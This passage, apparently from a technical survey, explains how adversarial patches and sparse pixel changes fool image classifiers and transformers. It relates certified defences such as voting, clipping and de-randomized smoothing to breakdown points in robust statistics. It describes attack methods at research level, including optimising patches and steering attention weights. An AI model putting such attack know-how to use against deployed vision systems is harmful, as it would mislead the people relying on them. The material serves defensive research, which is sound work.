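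On ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the same attack reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 to 17.2% with 20 changed pixels, 3.3% with 50 and 0.9% with 100. The most resistant of the five networks tested, a transformer trained against small changes to all the pixels, fell to 44.6%, 26.4% and 14.5% for the same numbers of pixels. These numbers happen to be close to the 90 changes that remove all the evidence in the two-class model. But a photograph of a dog with 50 changed pixels still shows a dog, so a better classifier could get it right.

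There is also the question of whether robustness on the training images carries over to new ones. Delgosha and colleagues' 2024 paper answers it for a single truncated linear classifier with two classes. If the weights minimise the robust error on n training images, then for any distribution of the data, with probability at least 1 − δ, their robust error on new images exceeds the best achievable by at most

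C √( (d/n) · ln( (e·n/d) · (B(d, 2k) + B(d, 2)) ) ) + 5 √( 2 ln(8/δ) / n ),

where B(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j of d coordinates and C is a constant whose value they do not give. The binomial coefficients appear because the label depends on which products survive truncation, and there are B(d, 2k) possible sets to drop.

The excess error tends to zero as n grows, but slowly. With MNIST's 784 pixels, 60,000 training images and k = 10, the first square root is 1.12. If C were 1, the bound would exceed 100%, and reducing the first term to 0.1 would take about eight million images. The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum against a perfect attacker, which practical training can only approximate.

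### Correlated pixels and contiguous patches

Real pixels are far from independent, which can force an attacker to overwrite more of them to erase the label. Suppose the 50,176 pixels form 12,544 blocks of four identical pixels, with the same total evidence as before. The attacker must overwrite two of the four copies to make a block ambiguous, and the average number of pixels overwritten to erase the label doubles from about 90 to 179. Liu and colleagues use this kind of redundancy to repair corrupt coordinates.

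Delgosha and colleagues extend their lower bound to correlated coordinates by multiplying the attacker's budget by 1/√ζ, where ζ is the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. ζ equals 1 for independent pixels and approaches 0 as some pixel becomes almost a linear combination of the others. For smooth images, the required budget can exceed the number of pixels, which makes the bound uninformative. They leave open the gap between the upper and lower bounds for correlated data. The √d threshold therefore applies to independent pixels and doesn't predict the budget needed to attack photographs.

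A patch is a special case of a sparse attack, so a guarantee against any k changed pixels also covers every patch of at most k pixels. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, k must be at least 1,024. No classifier in the independent model can have such a guarantee, because arbitrary changes to fewer than a tenth as many pixels can erase the label.

But the failure of the sparse guarantee doesn't show that a patch can succeed. The erasing attack selects pixels by their values, wherever they lie, and there are about 10²¹⁶⁹ ways to choose 1,024 pixels from the image, compared with 37,249 positions for a square patch of that size. In the same model, an attacker confined to one such square leaves 98% of the evidence unchanged.

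By the same calculation, an attacker must change a larger fraction of the inputs when the classifier aggregates fewer, more informative parts. If the same total evidence came from a 7-by-7 grid of independent local features, the attacker would need to change 2.8 of the 49 on average to erase the label, or 5.7% of the features, compared with 0.18% of the pixels. Whether a patch on 2% of the image affects fewer features than that depends on how many receptive fields it overlaps.

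## How a small region becomes a large fraction of the features

The fourth premise of the transfer argument, that a small region of the image is a small fraction of what the aggregation rule combines, can fail. The rule combines local features whose receptive fields overlap, so one pixel can affect several features. A patch covering 2% of the pixels can therefore affect 5% of the features in one network and all of them in another. Statisticians encountered the same problem in the 1990s with measurements taken at points on a map.

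### One bad measurement, four bad differences

Geostatistics deals with quantities that vary from place to place, such as the metal content of soil. Predicting the value at an unmeasured place requires knowing how much two measurements tend to differ at a given distance, and the variogram describes this. If Z(x) is the value at location x, the variogram at distance h, called the lag, is

2γ(h) = Var( Z(x + h) − Z(x) ).

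One estimates it by taking the difference between the values at every pair of points that distance apart and measuring how spread out the differences are. The standard deviation is a poor measure of spread here, because one wrong difference can make it arbitrarily large. Robust measures of spread have a breakdown point of about one half.

That half refers to the differences, but the errors occur in the measurements, as Genton (1998), in *Spatial Breakdown Point of Variogram Estimators*, pointed out. On a square grid with distances taken along rows and columns, a point in the interior has four neighbours at lag 1, so one bad measurement spoils four differences. Genton defined the spatial breakdown point as the fraction of bad measurements that the estimator tolerates wherever they lie. For a grid of 10 by 10 points and the best available measure of spread, it is much lower than one half:

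| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of differences | 180 | 160 | 140 | 120 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Spatial breakdown point | 22.5% | 20% | 20% | 22% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

At lag 1, the estimator tolerates 89 bad differences out of 180. Twenty-two isolated interior points spoil four differences each, or 88 in total, and a 23rd point breaks the estimator.

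The result depends heavily on where the bad points lie. Twenty-five isolated interior points spoil 100 differences at lag 1, which is more than half. The same number of points in a 5-by-5 interior block spoil only 60, because 40 of the differences are between two points of the block and count once instead of twice. Randomly placed points fall in between. In Genton's simulations, 25 random bad points spoiled about 44% of the differences on average, and the estimator could withstand roughly 30% of all points being bad when the bad points were placed at random.

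A block is not always the milder case, however. A 5-by-5 block cannot make the estimator break down at lag 1, but it can at lag 5. At that lag, every point of the grid belongs to exactly two pairs and no two points of the block form a pair, so any such block spoils 50 of the 100 differences, one more than the estimator tolerates.

Clouds often cause blocks of bad values in satellite images. In *Nonparametric directional variogram estimation in the presence of outlier blocks*, Gierse and Fried (2024) designed variogram estimators for such data. In one of their examples, 50 measurements lie on a line, and the estimator uses all 46 windows of five consecutive measurements. It breaks down when 21 windows contain a bad value. A block of l bad values touches l + 4 windows, so a single block must contain 17 bad values to cause breakdown. Isolated bad values touch up to five windows each, so five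 of them can cause it.

The size of the error depends on more than the number of spoiled windows or differences. In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid with up to 25% bad values, Gierse and Fried found that blocks distorted Genton's estimator much more than scattered outliers did.

### A median filter against noise and against a patch

For some computations on images, a solid block of corrupted pixels is far more harmful than scattered ones. A median filter, a standard remedy for stray black and white pixels, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. With a 5 by 5 window, the result stays within the range of the clean values if at most 12 of the 25 pixels are corrupted.

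Suppose each pixel of a 224-by-224 image is bad with probability 1%, independently of the others. The chance that a given window contains 13 or more bad pixels is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. Even with about 50,000 windows in the image, this will practically never happen, so the filter removes the noise.

A patch of 22 by 22 pixels also covers about 1% of the image. It fills 18 × 18 = 324 windows and covers most of the pixels in 472. Those 472 windows are centred on pixels inside the patch, which has 484, so the filter repairs only the other 12, three at each corner, and leaves the attacker in control of the rest.

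An attacker who didn't need a contiguous region could do more damage with slightly fewer pixels. The attacker could divide an area of 30 by 30 pixels into tiles of 5 by 5 and corrupt the same 13 positions in every tile, 468 pixels in total. Every window inside the area would then contain exactly 13 bad pixels, and the number of corrupt windows would be over 40% higher than for the patch.

The two examples differ in how many bad inputs it takes to spoil one output. One bad measurement spoils a difference, so at lag 1 errors do the most damage when they are spread out. A median window fails only when at least 13 of its pixels are bad, so errors spread thinly over the image don't make any window fail.

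### How many local features a patch can reach

A single pixel may be able to change any local feature in a convolutional network whose receptive field contains it, so such a feature is more like a difference between two values than like a median. A worst-case guarantee must therefore count every feature whose receptive field overlaps the patch as corrupt.

The number of such features follows from a short calculation along one axis. Let each receptive field be r pixels wide, and let s, the stride, be the distance between the starts of neighbouring fields. Field number i then covers the pixels from i·s to i·s + r − 1. A patch of width p that starts at pixel a covers the pixels from a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when

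a − r + 1 ≤ i·s ≤ a + p − 1.

This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers, of which at most one in every s, rounded up, is a multiple of s. The patch can therefore reach at most

k = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up, and at most k² in the whole grid. Xiang and colleagues use this formula in their defence. The count of l + 4 windows on Gierse and Fried's line is the special case with r = 5 and s = 1.

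A patch can affect a larger fraction of the features than of the pixels even when receptive fields don't overlap. If a classifier cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 49 separate 32-by-32 tiles, a patch the size of one tile can straddle the point where four tiles meet. It then covers 2% of the pixels but reaches 8% of the tiles.

BagNet-17, whose features each depend on a 17-by-17-pixel square, has a stride of 8 and produces a 26-by-26 grid of features from a 224-by-224-pixel image.

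| Patch width | Share of pixels | Features reached per axis | Features reached, out of 676 | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1% | 5 | 25 | 3.7% |
| 32 | 2% | 6 | 36 | 5.3% |
| 39 | 3% | 7 | 49 | 7.2% |

The share of features is between two and four times the share of pixels. This ratio falls as the patch grows, because the extra r − 1 pixels in the formula matter less for a wider patch.

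The size of the receptive field has a much larger effect. The fourth column of the next table gives the number of features a 32-pixel patch can reach. The last column gives the share of the image that a square patch must cover to reach half the features, enough to break down a median of the local scores.

| Network | Field width | Features | Reached by a 32-pixel patch | Patch that reaches half |
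|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 729 | 25 (3.4%) | 42% of the image |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 676 | 36 (5.3%) | 33% of the image |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 576 | 64 (11.1%) | 19% of the image |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 49 | 49 (100%) | a single pixel |

ResNet-50's receptive fields are wider than the image, and the network fills the part outside the image with zeros. Each field extends 241 pixels from its centre in each direction. Since no two pixels are more than 223 pixels apart along either axis, every pixel lies in the receptive field of every feature.

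The fourth premise is therefore close to true for the BagNets if we measure the share of features instead of the share of pixels. It is false for ResNet-50, where the aggregation rule's breakdown point gives no protection because no rule can recover a label from features that are all corrupt.

Wide receptive fields also explain how a patch can work from a distance. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) apply the same formula to object detectors, which must find and name every object in a picture. They note that attackers have made detectors miss an object with a patch placed far from it.

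### What a patch does to ResNet-50

A pixel in a feature's receptive field can influence the feature, but the influence may be tiny. Xiang and colleagues explain this by counting the paths from an input to an output. With two layers whose windows are three cells wide, a feature depends on five inputs, which have 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 paths to it. With ten such layers, the central input has 8,953 paths and each of the outermost inputs still has only one. A feature therefore depends mostly on the middle of its receptive field, and k² is an upper bound on the damage.

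To measure how many of ResNet-50's local features a patch corrupts, they attacked it with a square patch covering 3% of the pixels. They optimised the patch for 500 steps at each of five random positions per image and kept the best result. They then computed the label that each local feature would have given alone. The table gives the percentage of these labels that were wrong for 5,000 ImageNet images and for two easier datasets with ten classes each. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 is the set of small colour photographs used in the sparse attacks.

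| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local labels, no attack | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local labels, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Wrong final labels, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

On ImageNet, the patch raised the share of wrong local labels by 24.5 percentage points, about eight times its share of the pixels. This net figure understates the damage because a feature whose label was already wrong can also change. At least 61% of the initially correct local labels became wrong. On the other two datasets, where more local labels were initially correct, the share of wrong labels rose by about 40 points.

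The failures result from the size of the corrupted scores as well as how far the corruption spreads. On ImageNette, 43.6% of the local labels were still right under attack, yet the final label was wrong for nearly every image. Xiang and colleagues found that the patch also produced extremely large scores for the wrong class, which dominate a mean. A different aggregation rule can limit the effect of large scores, but it can help much less on ImageNet, where only 15.6% of the local labels were still right.

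### Attention reaches everything in one layer

A convolutional network needs many layers to build up wide receptive fields, but a vision transformer needs only one. It turns each piece of the image, typically one of 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. Most designs add a class token, which gathers information from the others and determines the label. In every layer, each token i produces a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of them lists of d numbers. Token i then receives a weighted mean of all the values, in which the weight of token j is

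aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d).

The exponential in softmax attention is never zero, so after the first layer every token depends on every piece of the image. A patch that covers one piece can therefore affect all the tokens, just as any single pixel can affect all the final features in ResNet-50.

Attention is also vulnerable because its weights depend on the data. In an ordinary mean of 197 bounded values, changing one moves the result by at most 0.5% of their range. In attention, the attacker can also change the key of the patch's token, and so its weight. Suppose all the exponents for some query are equal, so each token has a weight of 0.5%. Raising the exponent of one token by 5 gives it 43% of the weight, and raising it by 10 gives it 99%. The result is then almost entirely the attacker's value, so bounding the values helps little.

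The experiments in *Give Me Your Attention* show that the queries in a layer of a trained network often lie close together, as do the keys, with a wide gap between the two groups. Moving a single key towards the queries can then make it the best match for nearly all of them. Ordinary attacks make little use of this because they follow the gradient, and the part that passes through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the part that passes through the values. The paper's attack therefore adds a term that directly rewards a close match between the queries and the patch's key.

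The patch in the main experiment replaced exactly one piece, in the top left corner of the image. It covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 pixel image. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images. ViT-B is a standard vision transformer, and DeiT-B has the same design but was trained differently.

| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
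| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | not applicable |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |

The comparison with ResNet-50 is somewhat unfair to the transformers, because the patch was in the corner, and a patch in the centre might do more damage to a convolutional network. But the corner seldom contains the object, so a patch there shows how far attention can carry its effect. The same method worked on an object detector with an attention stage. A patch on less than 0.64% of the image, aimed at one token out of at least 625, reduced the detector's average precision from 54.4 to 2.1, even though the evaluation ignored objects that mostly overlapped the patch.

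Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made a fairer comparison by training a ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-small, in the same way. They also compared deliberate corruption with natural corruption, such as noise and blur. The figures are the percentages of correctly classified images that the models misclassified after corruption.

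| Corrupted pieces, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 96, natural corruption | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 196, natural corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| 1, adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2, adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4, adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer was more robust than ResNet-50 to natural corruption of half the image, but much less robust to an adversarial patch covering 0.5% of it. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. Attention gives naturally corrupted pieces little weight, much as a robust estimator discounts outliers, but an attacker can design a piece that receives a lot of weight. In tests on a smaller transformer and a smaller convolutional network, the position of the patch made little difference to the transformer, whereas attacks on the convolutional network succeeded mostly near the centre.

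They propose dividing the exponents by a constant, the temperature, to even out the weights. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would reduce the attacker's share from 99% to 43%. This improved robustness in their tests, but every token still depends on the patch, so the number of corrupt tokens stays the same.

More recent transformers are also vulnerable, to very different degrees. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and van Oers (2025) used patch techniques from convolutional networks against four transformers that decide whether a picture contains a person. The attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against the most resistant model, 65% against the newest, which is based on DINOv3, and 99.97% against the least resistant. Cools and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data and the training method strongly influence how vulnerable a model is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues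 describe patches as attracting attention to their own token and thereby steering the class token.

The class token can also pass information back to the rest of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) studies this without an attacker, mainly in a large transformer called DINOv2-L. In the middle layers, some tokens from empty background directed up to 40% of their attention to the class token. A few layers later, these tokens grew unusually large, and the class token began to attend to them. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the class token reduced the average size of the affected tokens by 76% and their share of the class token's attention from 0.29 to 0.12.

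They also analyse a simplified transformer in which every image token gives at least a fraction ε of its attention to the class token in each layer. Each layer then multiplies the relative difference between the image tokens and the class token by at most 1 − ε/2. With ε = 0.2, at most 35% of the difference remains after ten layers. A patch that has captured the class token could spread its influence to every other token this way, although Ma and colleagues did not test that.

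This finding undermines the transfer argument even for unattacked images. The token for a patch of lawn may contain information about a dog elsewhere in the image, so a median over the final tokens wouldn't combine separate pieces of local evidence. Blocking attention to the class token makes the tokens more local, but they still attend to one another.

### The same pixels in different places

For BagNet-17, having a patch's pixels all in one block helps the defender, so the dependence among them is not why the fourth premise fails. A patch of 1,024 pixels, 2% of the image, reaches 36 of the 676 features. If each pixel were instead bad with probability 2%, independently of the others, a receptive field of 289 pixels would be clean with probability 0.98²⁸⁹, or about 0.3%. By the same arithmetic as for cellwise contamination, all but about two of the features would be affected by a bad pixel.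 A sparse attacker, who can choose the positions, needs only 81 pixels to reach every feature, because a well-placed pixel lies in nine receptive fields.

In ResNet-50 and in transformers, one pixel reaches every feature, so the positions of the corrupt pixels don't affect how many features the attacker can reach. In the median filter, a block of corrupt pixels is far worse than independent noise. The outcome in each case depends on how the computation spreads the corrupt pixels and how many of them it takes to spoil one of the values that the final rule combines. The replacement breakdown point requires only a limit on the number of corruptions, not independence, but that limit must hold after the network has mixed the pixels.

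The designer can impose such a limit on any kind of network. Xiang and colleagues point out that one can cut the image into small crops and have a network classify each one separately. The receptive field is then the crop, so a transformer that classifies crops of 32 by 32 pixels has r = 32, even if attention mixes all the pixels within each crop.

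## Clipping and voting over local predictions

Breakdown reasoning yields a theorem about patches when there are limits on how many local predictions a patch can reach and how much each prediction can contribute to the result. Small receptive fields or separate crops limit the number of predictions a patch can reach. Designers limit each prediction's contribution by counting votes or clipping scores.

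### A lead of more than 2k votes

Suppose that each of n parts of an image votes for a class, and that a patch can reach at most k parts wherever the attacker puts it. Let N(c) be the number of votes for class c on the clean image and N′(c) the number after the attack. Each part the patch reaches can add or remove at most one vote for any class. For the winning class a and a rival b, therefore,

N′(a) − N′(b) ≥ (N(a) − k) − (N(b) + k) = N(a) − N(b) − 2k.

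If class a leads every rival by more than 2k votes, the right-hand side is positive and no permitted patch can change the label. For example, if "dog" has six votes and "toaster" has three, corrupting one vote leaves "dog" ahead by at least 5 to 4, but corrupting two can put "toaster" ahead 5 to 4. The proof also covers parts that abstain or vote for several classes, because each part still gives each class at most one vote.

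This applies the earlier bound on the mean of nine leads between −1 and 1 to every pair of classes, and it doesn't require the votes to be independent. The number of corrupted votes k that the classifier can tolerate depends on the image. If the vote is unanimous, it tolerates any k below n/2, which is essentially the most that any non-constant classifier can tolerate. With a lead of 10% of the votes, k must be below 5% of n.

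### One vote for each band of the image

Levine and Feizi apply this rule in a defence called de-randomized smoothing. Their network classifies an image from one vertical band at a time, each s pixels wide. Extra colour channels mark the pixels outside the band as missing, which distinguishes them from black pixels. A band starts at every column and wraps around at the edge, so an image w pixels wide produces w votes. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 of the bands, as in the feature-count formula with a stride of 1.

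The ImageNet experiments use images 299 pixels wide and bands 25 pixels wide. A square patch covering 1% of the pixels is 30 pixels wide and overlaps 54 of the 299 bands, so the winner must lead by more than 108 votes. If only two classes receive votes and no band abstains, the winner needs at least 204 of the 299 votes.

| Share of pixels | Patch width | Bands reached, out of 299 | Lead must exceed |
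|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 54 (18%) | 108 |
| 2% | 42 | 66 (22%) | 132 |
| 3% | 52 | 76 (25%) | 152 |

The voting rule does not assume that a patch is contiguous. Contiguity affects only k, the number of bands the patch reaches. The 900 pixels of the 1% patch reach 54 bands, whereas twelve single pixels spaced 25 columns apart would reach all 299.

An earlier defence by Levine and Feizi, designed for sparse attacks, based each vote on a random selection of pixels from the whole image. A patch can affect more of these votes than it could if each vote used a block of adjacent pixels. On an image of 8 by 8 pixels with a 3-by-3 patch, four randomly chosen pixels include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, while a 2-by-2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time. Networks can also classify real images more easily from adjacent pixels than from scattered ones. A defence against sparse attacks,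 by contrast, has to keep any single pixel from affecting many votes. Feature partition aggregation, the method of *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023), does this by dividing the pixels among the members of an ensemble, and its guarantee holds wherever the altered pixels lie.

Using bands also removes the randomness. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ ways to choose 45 of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, so a defence based on random pixels can only estimate each class's share of the votes from a sample. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 bands, and the network can classify all of them. In Levine and Feizi's validation tests, this raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%, because the certificate no longer had to allow for sampling error.

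The network can also abstain when no class scores above a threshold. Many bands of a handwritten digit are completely black, and a forced vote from such a band is arbitrary. Adding the threshold raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 22.2% to 53.2%. On CIFAR-10, where very few bands are blank, it rose by less than a percentage point.

On the CIFAR-10 test set, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, de-randomized smoothing had 83.8% clean and 57.6% certified accuracy. The first certified defence, by Chiang and colleagues, had reached 47.8% and 30.3% by computing, layer by layer, how much a patch could change each number in the network. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, de-randomized smoothing had 44.6% clean and 13.9% certified accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had reduced Local Gradient Smoothing to an accuracy similar to that 13.9% with one attack, but the certified figure holds for every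 attack with a square patch of that size.

The restriction to squares is a serious limitation for vertical bands, because a strip 299 pixels wide and 3 pixels high also covers 1% of the image but reaches every band. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested 24-pixel patches of various shapes on CIFAR-10. Against patches 12 pixels wide and 2 high, the certified accuracy of the band method was close to zero. With bands 4 pixels wide, such a patch reaches 15 of the 32 bands, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 30 votes out of 32. Square blocks avoid the problem, but they are much slower to evaluate because there is one for every pixel position.

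### Clipped scores

A vote discards the strength of the evidence. Clipped BagNet, which Zhang, Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps some of it. As Xiang and colleagues describe the method, it takes the local scores u of a BagNet and replaces each with

tanh(0.05u − 1)

before adding them up. The result always lies between −1 and 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.76, a score of 20 becomes 0 and a score of 60 becomes 0.96, so an attacker gains almost nothing by raising a score from 60 to 500. The curve is a smooth version of Huber's clipping, with one difference. Huber's estimator clips deviations from a centre that it estimates from the data, whereas this function is centred on a fixed score of 20, which the attacker can't move.

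At each feature the patch reaches, the worst outcome is −1 for the right class and +1 for a rival, which contributes −2 to the lead, so the label is safe if the features outside the patch's reach give the right class a lead of more than 2k. This condition resembles the voting rule, but its lead excludes the k affected features. The lead over the whole image would have to exceed 4k, because the patch can change one feature's contribution from +2 to −2. On BagNet-17, the lead over the unaffected features must exceed 50, 72 or 98 for patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of the pixels.

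Xiang and colleagues compared the two defences in 2020. The table gives percentages of test images, and the last three columns are certified accuracies for square patches.

| Defence and dataset | Clean | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet, ImageNette | 94.9 | 74.6 | 60.9 | 45.9 |
| De-randomized smoothing, ImageNette | 92.1 | 82.3 | 79.1 | 75.7 |
| Clipped BagNet, ImageNet | 49.5 | 13.4 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
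| De-randomized smoothing, ImageNet | 44.4 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 11.2 |

Clipped BagNet has higher clean accuracy on both datasets, but its certified accuracy falls much faster as the patch grows. Part of the reason is probably that the number of features a patch can affect grows faster than the number of bands. Between the 1% and the 3% patch, the number of affected features nearly doubles for BagNet-17, while the number of affected bands rises by only 41%, because it depends only on the patch's width.

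Both defences lose much clean accuracy on ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.1%. Most of the loss comes from limiting each prediction to a small region of the image, since even an unclipped BagNet-17 reaches only 56.5%.

### Counting only the votes out of reach

Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, uses a network with small receptive fields that produces votes directly. For each region and class, a step function turns the score into 1 if it is at least zero and into 0 otherwise, so a region can vote for several classes or for none. Let dᵢ be the vote of region i for the right class minus its vote for a given rival, which makes dᵢ equal to −1, 0 or 1. At worst, a patch turns dᵢ into −1 in every region it reaches. The label is therefore safe from a patch at a given position if, for every rival,

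(sum of dᵢ over the regions out of reach) > (number of regions within reach).

An image is certified if this holds at all positions. The 2k rule is more pessimistic because it assumes that every region within reach originally voted for the right class and against the rival. In Metzen and Yatsura's illustration, the right class leads by 5 votes and the patch reaches three regions. The 2k rule requires a lead of more than 6, so it can't certify the image. But those three regions contribute only 1 vote to the lead. The other 4 come from regions out of reach, and the patch can give the rival at most 3 votes, so the label is safe.

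Unlike the 2k rule, the tighter condition uses contiguity to determine which votes a patch can corrupt together. For the same network, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 18.9% to 22.9% against patches covering 2% of the image. On CIFAR-10 the gain was about three percentage points. Checking every patch position takes almost no extra time, because running totals over the grid directly give the sum for any rectangle of regions.

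The training follows from the 2k rule. Metzen and Yatsura don't fix the patch size in advance, and instead treat k as equally likely to be anything from 0 to some limit R. An image with a lead of D votes is certified whenever k is below D/2, so the probability that the certificate fails is

1 − min(D/2, R)/R

for any lead that isn't negative. Lowering this probability means raising the lead until it reaches 2R, beyond which there is nothing to gain. The training objective therefore rewards the lead over the strongest rival up to that cap. A step function has zero slope almost everywhere, which would leave the training algorithm without a direction, so they substitute the slope of a smooth curve during training.

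Their best CIFAR-10 network has receptive fields 7 pixels wide, and its training caps the lead at 512 of the 1,024 regions. This cap equals the 2k threshold for patches of 10 by 10 pixels, which reach k = 256 regions by the feature-count formula. Against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the network has 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy. It certifies 10,000 images in 43 seconds, while de-randomized smoothing with blocks takes 788 seconds, because one pass through the network produces all the votes. Against rectangular patches of 24 pixels, certified accuracy is at least 40% whatever the patch's proportions.

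Even the tighter condition is conservative, since it assumes that the attacker fully controls every vote whose receptive field overlaps the patch. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked their own networks, the patch usually flipped the votes in the middle of the affected area but was less successful near the edge, where it covers only a corner of the receptive field.

Masking defences such as PatchCURE have since surpassed the ImageNet results of 2020 and 2021, but voting is still used, with better networks. Zhou and colleagues, for example, use a voting defence built on a vision transformer as one of their baselines. Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) report in *Filtered-ViT* that replacing the ResNet in de-randomized smoothing with a vision transformer raised certified accuracy significantly, because transformers work better on images that are mostly missing. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness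 Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) extends vote-based certification to guarantee that the right label stays among the top few.

### Why the median is a poor classifier

All these defences add up bounded values. Taking the median of local predictions instead has a serious weakness, because the object often occupies less than half of the image. The transfer argument would nevertheless favour the median, because no shift-equivariant estimator has a higher breakdown point.

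Taking the median of local votes can leave an image without a label even when counting them gives a certified one. If a vote for a class counts as 1 and any other vote as 0, the median for that class is 1 only when at least half of the parts vote for it. In de-randomized smoothing, a class with 130 of the 299 votes can win with a certificate against 1% patches, provided no rival has more than 21. The median is then 0 for every class.

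Scores have the same problem. Suppose that 120 of BagNet-17's 676 features cover a dog, and each scores "dog" 10 higher than "toaster". The other 556 cover lawn, and each scores "toaster" 0.5 higher than "dog". A patch on 2% of the image can corrupt 36 features, and in the worst case all 36 are among those covering the dog. A negative number in the table means that the label is wrong.

| Aggregation rule | Lead without a patch | Lowest lead with a patch |
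|---|---|---|
| Sum | 922 | no limit |
| Sum of leads clipped to ±10 | 922 | 202 |
| Sum of leads clipped to ±5 | 322 | −38 |
| Sum of leads clipped to ±1 | −158 | −230 |
| Truncated sum, dropping 36 leads at each end | 580 | 202 |
| Votes, abstaining if the lead is below 1 | 120 | 48 |
| Median | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A patch can't change the median's label in this example, but that label is already wrong. Tightening the clip limits what the attacker can add, but it also reduces the evidence from the dog by the same factor while leaving the faint evidence from the lawn unchanged. With a very tight clip, only the sign of each lead counts, and the sum becomes a majority vote. For two classes and an odd number of parts, that vote gives the same label as the median. Abstention corrects the vote in this example because the lawn parts are then not counted.

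The example is artificial, but Xiang and colleagues measured the same effect on ImageNette. They clipped the local scores of undefended networks to between 0 and an upper limit and recorded clean accuracy.

| Network | No clipping | Limit 50 | Limit 15 | Limit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
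| BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |

The tightest clip lowers accuracy by less than a point for ResNet-50, eight points for BagNet-17 and almost nineteen for BagNet-9. Xiang and colleagues explain that a network with small receptive fields makes few correct local predictions, and these need large scores to outweigh the rest. Shrinking the receptive fields reduces the number of features a patch can reach, but it also concentrates the evidence in fewer large scores, so clipping them lowers accuracy more. Xiang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at the largest score that occurs in clean images, which does not reduce clean accuracy. In the example, this is the clip at ±10.

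How much accuracy a network loses to clipping or voting depends partly on its training. Xiang and colleagues compared raw scores with votes, using their own aggregation rule, robust masking, against a 1% patch. For BagNet-17, switching to votes lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 85.7% and certified accuracy from 89.0% to 77.3%. For the network that classifies bands, the switch lowered clean accuracy by only half a percentage point and raised certified accuracy from 76.9% to 82.5%. They attribute the difference to training, since BagNet-17 had been trained to produce scores for averaging. BagCert's results are consistent with this explanation, since it is trained with the step function in place.

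### Medians in later defences

Xiang and colleagues proposed aggregating local features with medians and truncated means from robust statistics. These rules are attractive partly because some have no parameters. A median, for example, does not need the upper limit on patch size that masking and truncation require.

A year later, Xiang and Mittal listed clipping, masking and majority voting as the aggregation rules used in provable defences. Beliaev and colleagues had meanwhile introduced truncation into neural networks, but in the first layer and to defend against sparse attacks.

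Several later defences take medians of quantities other than local predictions. Khanal and colleagues replace each pixel with a weighted median of its surroundings, combining windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, and then apply de-randomized smoothing with a vision transformer. On ImageNet, with four patches of 1% each in the corners of the image, accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 79.8% without an attack. The 46.3% was measured under one type of attack and is not certified. The filter can't remove such patches by itself. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 1% patch is 22 pixels wide, and for 256 of its 484 pixels even the largest window lies entirely inside the patch. The weights are also larger for pixels similar in colour to the one being replaced, so inside a patch they tend to be larger for other patch pixels.

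*CEAR* (2026) combines the class probabilities from several networks by their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This helps if only a minority of the networks go wrong. But each network receives the whole image, so a single patch can affect all of them.

### Treating the patch as an outlier

Robust statisticians also find outliers and remove or shrink them, and several patch defences do the same, but with no proven guarantee about the label. Yu, Chen and colleagues observe in *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* that a patch usually produces, at its own position, a feature vector far longer than the others. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They insert layers throughout the network that shorten any vector longer than α times the average length on that layer's grid, with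 α around 1.

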